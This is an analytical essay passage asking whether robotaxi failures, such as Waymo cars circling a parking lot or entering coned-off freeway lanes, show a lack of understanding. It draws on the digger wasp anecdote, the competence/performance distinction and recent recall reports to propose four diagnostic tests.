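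In *Machines Like Us* (2022), the computer scientists Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque give a reason to accept the argument. They describe common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively to reach ordinary, practical goals. In their view, a system can become an expert at routine tasks by training on many examples, but it has nothing to fall back on when something happens that the examples didn't cover. A person who finds a cone on the hood can work out what to do from knowing that cones are light and that people play pranks.

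Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, reaches a similar conclusion in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She compares driving systems with language models and argues that both rely on statistical patterns and cannot grasp context that a person would consider. She therefore expects failures that are hard to predict, such as sudden braking for no reason.

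Language models can now explain what a traffic cone is for, but that alone doesn't meet Brachman and Levesque's definition, which requires a system to use its knowledge. In some driving models, the written reasoning has little effect on the planned path.

Waymo's safety record partly answers Cummings. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the cars rely only on statistical patterns, those patterns are good enough to prevent most serious crashes. But a car can avoid crashes partly by being cautious, so the record doesn't show that the cars understand why a street is blocked.

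### The digger wasp

The argument that easy confusion shows a lack of understanding is older than robotaxis, and its classic example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, one wasp did this forty times.

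The wasp seems thoughtful until somebody interferes, and then the repetition suggests that she never knew what the inspection was for. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for 30 years and asked whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that it misreports the evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who described the experiment in 1879, did move one wasp's cricket forty times, but in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few repetitions. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three days, and each time she broke out of the loop after at most seven repetitions. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although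 his probable source mentions it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

The repetition is real, but many wasps break out of it. In the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 positions around the burrow, one after another. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

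Repeating a routine may also be useful. Brockmann thought the wasps repeated their visit to the burrow because prey can easily get stuck there if they pull it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps, found that some of them go inside to turn around, so they have to learn a new movement before they can skip the visit. A robotaxi's stop may also have a purpose even if it looks pointless, such as keeping the car from dragging whatever is touching it.

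Gerard Baerends found that wasps of another species repeated the visit up to twenty times before they broke out of the loop. But these wasps could also remember the state of several nests at once, and a single inspection determined how many caterpillars a wasp brought to a nest for the rest of the day. An animal can be rigid in one routine and flexible in another, which is evidence against assuming that a simple failure shows how a system handles everything else.

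Keijzer suggests two reasons why people keep repeating the anecdote. It suits both people who think human minds are special and people who think humans are machines too. It also shows the wasp under an experimenter's complete control, and people may instinctively stop regarding such a creature as an agent. The second reason could apply to robotaxis, since a car that anyone can stop with a cone looks like a mere machine, however well it was driving a minute earlier. Bridle's salt ring has become a similar anecdote, which people have often retold as a working trap.

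But the corrected story is no defense of the cars. The wasps that escaped did so on their own, some after a few repetitions and others after as many as twenty. Johns's car drove eight laps and apparently left only after Waymo's staff stepped in. Some wasp colonies were also better at escaping than others, but Waymo's cars share their software, so no group of them would do better than another.

### Knowledge that behaviour doesn't show

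The imaginary driver with both legs in plaster understood the cone but couldn't remove it. Psychologists and linguists would say this driver had competence but not performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) explains that competence usually means the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance means the observable behaviour of a system using that capacity.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish what machines know from what they do, as they already do with babies and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control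 of their hands.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

In the past, image-recognition networks labeled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These answers look less absurd given that the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone placed a similar restriction on people, the people agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

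Researchers also trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. All nine did little or no better than guessing. The networks chose between the same two labels as people, so a difference in labels can't explain this failure. Firestone concludes that this difference between people and networks was probably a deep one, at least for the networks of that time.

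For robotaxis, the distinction weakens the claim that anyone who understood the situation would have got out of it. But an engineer could use it to excuse any failure by supposing that the car understood the situation anyway. Engineers can guard against this by removing whatever might have kept the car from acting on that understanding, then testing it again. Wan and colleagues' experiment with the boxes came close to such a test, because the software had perfect information and a clear lane, and it still stopped.

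Even that result is hard to classify, because the system contained the knowledge but the planner did not use it well. It is therefore clearer to ask what each part of the system lacked than whether the car understood.

Good driving doesn't prove general understanding. The blog post *Performance and Competence* summarises Rodney Brooks's argument that when a person does something intellectually demanding, others can assume that the person can do many other demanding things, but that this assumption fails for machines. Anyone who can drive across San Francisco can also recognise a prank, while a robotaxi may not. By the same reasoning, a silly failure is weaker evidence against a machine than against a person. A human driver who could not leave an open parking lot would probably be ill or drunk, and unsafe everywhere else, but a robotaxi with the same problem may drive well on the next street.

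### Deliberate stops and human mistakes

A car may also stop because the company wants it to, however well it understands the scene. In the attack on Doug Fulop's car, for example, the car stayed where it was because of company policy.

Suppose a car is equally likely to have a good or a shallow understanding of traffic. If a car with a good understanding would stop for an object on its hood 90% of the time, and a car with a shallow one 99% of the time, then a stop raises the probability of a shallow understanding only from 50% to 52%. But if a car with a good understanding would drive eight laps of a parking lot once in a million trips, and a car with a shallow one once in 50,000, then the laps are 20 times as likely with a shallow understanding and raise its probability from 50% to 95%. These figures are invented, but they show why a loop, which no company wants its cars to drive, can be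 much stronger evidence than a stop.

People get stuck and make mistakes too. A Toyota parked across the lane blocks a human driver just as it blocks a Waymo, and most drivers would stop for a man standing in front of the car. Drivers have also followed satellite navigation into water. Firestone describes an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a cat until networks with a simulated human retina labelled it a dog. People who saw the picture briefly also thought it was a dog.

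*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. A fair comparison for a robotaxi would be a real driver, who may be tired, late and new to the city. But even that driver would probably realise by the third lap of an unfamiliar parking lot that something was wrong.

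### Four tests

Whether a car got stuck is a poor guide to what it understood. Four further questions are more useful:

1. Would a person who could use only the pedals and the steering wheel do better?
2. Does the system detect that it is making no progress?
3. Does a repair carry over to variants of the problem?
4. Does the system treat an object according to its meaning?

The pedals-and-wheel test puts a person under the same limits as the machine, as Zhou and Firestone did by giving people a fixed list of labels. The person has to stay in the seat, can't speak to anyone outside and must follow the company's rules. If the person would get stuck too, the car's failure is almost no evidence about whether it understands. Researchers could run the test in a driving simulator with recordings from the cars, but nobody seems to have done so.

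An incident in November 2026 came close to a natural version of the test. California's highway police sometimes slow a freeway by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on, for example to clear debris ahead. A Waymo tried to overtake one of these rolling roadblocks, and Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Hogan (2026), in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, remembers meeting a rolling roadblock soon after moving to California. Hogan had no idea what it was, but slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that the swerving officer probably didn't want to be passed. This required no hands or local knowledge, only a sensible guess about what the police wanted. It is one driver's memory, but it suggests that the Waymo's problem was not a physical limit.

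The progress test comes from the Peckhams' wasp. A system that repeats a failed action indefinitely fails the test and lacks something the wasp had. Passing is less informative, because a simple timer can detect a lack of progress. The system also has to change its plan or get effective help in response.

The repair test checks whether fixing one failure also fixes similar ones. If a car understands lane closures in general and has trouble only with one odd arrangement, a single repair should fix that arrangement and others like it. If it relies on surface regularities, each new arrangement may need its own repair. Hogan expects Waymo to solve unusual cases one at a time, as people do when they learn to drive. But a person who has learned to stay behind a weaving police car doesn't need a separate lesson for a weaving fire engine. A weakness of the test is that the result also depends on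 the engineers, since a hasty patch may fail on variants even if the system could have learned the general rule.

The meaning test varies an object's appearance and its meaning separately. A system that responds to meaning should behave differently when a cone is on the road, on the car's hood or on the back of a truck, even though the cone looks much the same. It should also respond to a row of barrels as it would to a row of cones when both close the same lane.

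NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall of Waymo cars. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might be unable to cross might slow down but not stop. The software detected the water and responded to it, but too weakly given what deep water can do to a car. Engineers may have wanted to avoid stops on fast roads, which are also dangerous, but Waymo treated the behaviour as a defect.

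NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the other recall, which concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded in its stop sign. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars for a similar fault, because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The causes may differ, but in both cases the cars failed to keep waiting until someone released them.

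### The tests applied to five failures

The table applies the tests to the cone on the hood, the painted ring, the boxes beside the lane, the honking in the parking lot and Johns's circling car.

| Failure | Would a person with only pedals and a wheel do better? | Did the system detect that it was making no progress? | Did a repair carry over to variants? | Did the system treat the object by its meaning? |
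|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | Partly: the person could perhaps pull over, but not remove the cone | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Painted ring | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Boxes | Yes | No | Unknown | No |
| Honking | Yes | Does not apply, since the cars still parked | No, for the first patch | No |
| Circling car | Probably | Yes, but it kept circling | Unknown | Unknown |

Nine of the 20 answers are unknown. The ring's are unknown because nobody seems to have tested a robotaxi in one. Waymo could probably fill most of the gaps for the cone and the circling car from its logs, and the logs from Cruise's cars would help with the cone.

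Only the cone failure can be explained by a physical limit, and only partly. A person confined to the driver's seat could have driven out of the ring, passed between the boxes and stopped honking. But that doesn't show what each car lacked. The car at the boxes lacked a sensible value for its safety buffer, and the circling car may have lacked a record of its failed attempts.

The boxes produced the worst results. The evidence for them is also the clearest, because anyone can read the code. Autoware would have waited forever, and Apollo left the same buffer around a cardboard box as around any other stationary object. But these were research systems from several years ago, and they followed rules that programmers wrote.

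Of the five cases, honking is the only one in which cars in commercial service clearly failed both the repair test and the meaning test. The cars honked at other Waymos that had no driver to warn, and the first patch apparently worked only inside the lot. The patch may have been narrow only because Waymo was in a hurry. Cars entering closed freeway lanes are a more serious case, which Waymo has tried to fix more than once.

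### Cones across a freeway lane

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures that included improving its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed them off.

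Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight than before relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. By 29 June every car that could drive without a human had it.

The problem returned in the autumn, when Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the regulator's report on the new recall, quoted by Wilkins. On 9 November three more cars entered freeway lanes coned off for construction.

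There were no collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall, which covered all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of the month it still had no final remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

Reducing exposure may mean keeping cars away from closures, for example by rerouting them, rather than improving how they recognise a closed lane. A car that avoids a list of closures can still enter one that isn't on the list, and this shows little about its understanding. The three cars on 9 November therefore may not show that the repair failed to carry over.

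Three days is also too short to measure how much the update helped. If the eight earlier incidents happened at eight different closures over 37 days, the rate was about 0.65 closures every three days. If the update had no effect, the chance of at least one more closure going wrong within three days was 1 − e^−0.65, or 48%. If it halved the rate, the chance was still 28%. The three cars count as one closure because Rivers describes them as entering a single construction zone. The update did not end the problem, and it is unclear whether it reduced it.

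The June repair is a better test, because Waymo designed it partly to improve recognition. The 11 incidents that followed are real evidence of shallow understanding, but the evidence has gaps. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the rate of incidents fell without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. The June recall covered only cars with the fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also included the sixth generation. The published accounts don't describe the eight closures in enough detail to tell whether they were new variants or the same kind as before.

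In June, Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had also kept operating after quick fixes for flooded roads and school buses, and that more incidents had followed. He asked whether end-to-end machine learning makes such faults harder to fix. That is plausible, because an engineer can change a written rule directly but has to retrain a network and check what else has changed. But some of the quick fixes restricted where the cars could drive, and their failure is better evidence of gaps in Waymo's knowledge of the roads than of faults in its networks.

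The closed lanes also bear on the meaning test, because a row of cones marks a boundary even though there are gaps between the cones. For the seven cars in May, NHTSA's report gives two possible causes, either or both of which may apply. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, in which case it probably treated the cones as separate obstacles with room to pass between them. Or it may have recognised the zone but given more weight to avoiding some other hazard. In that case it had detected what the cones meant, and the fault was in how it weighed the two dangers, much like the badly chosen safety buffer in Apollo.

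The November recall has not settled this. The phrase Wilkins quotes, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]", again combines recognition with the decision that follows. He credits it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles but links to the federal recall report.

Once Waymo has a fix, it could separate the two causes by testing the cars on closures unlike those its engineers used to develop the fix, such as ones marked with barrels instead of cones or with a few cones knocked over. The engineers could then check the logs to see whether the software labelled each lane as closed before the car entered it.
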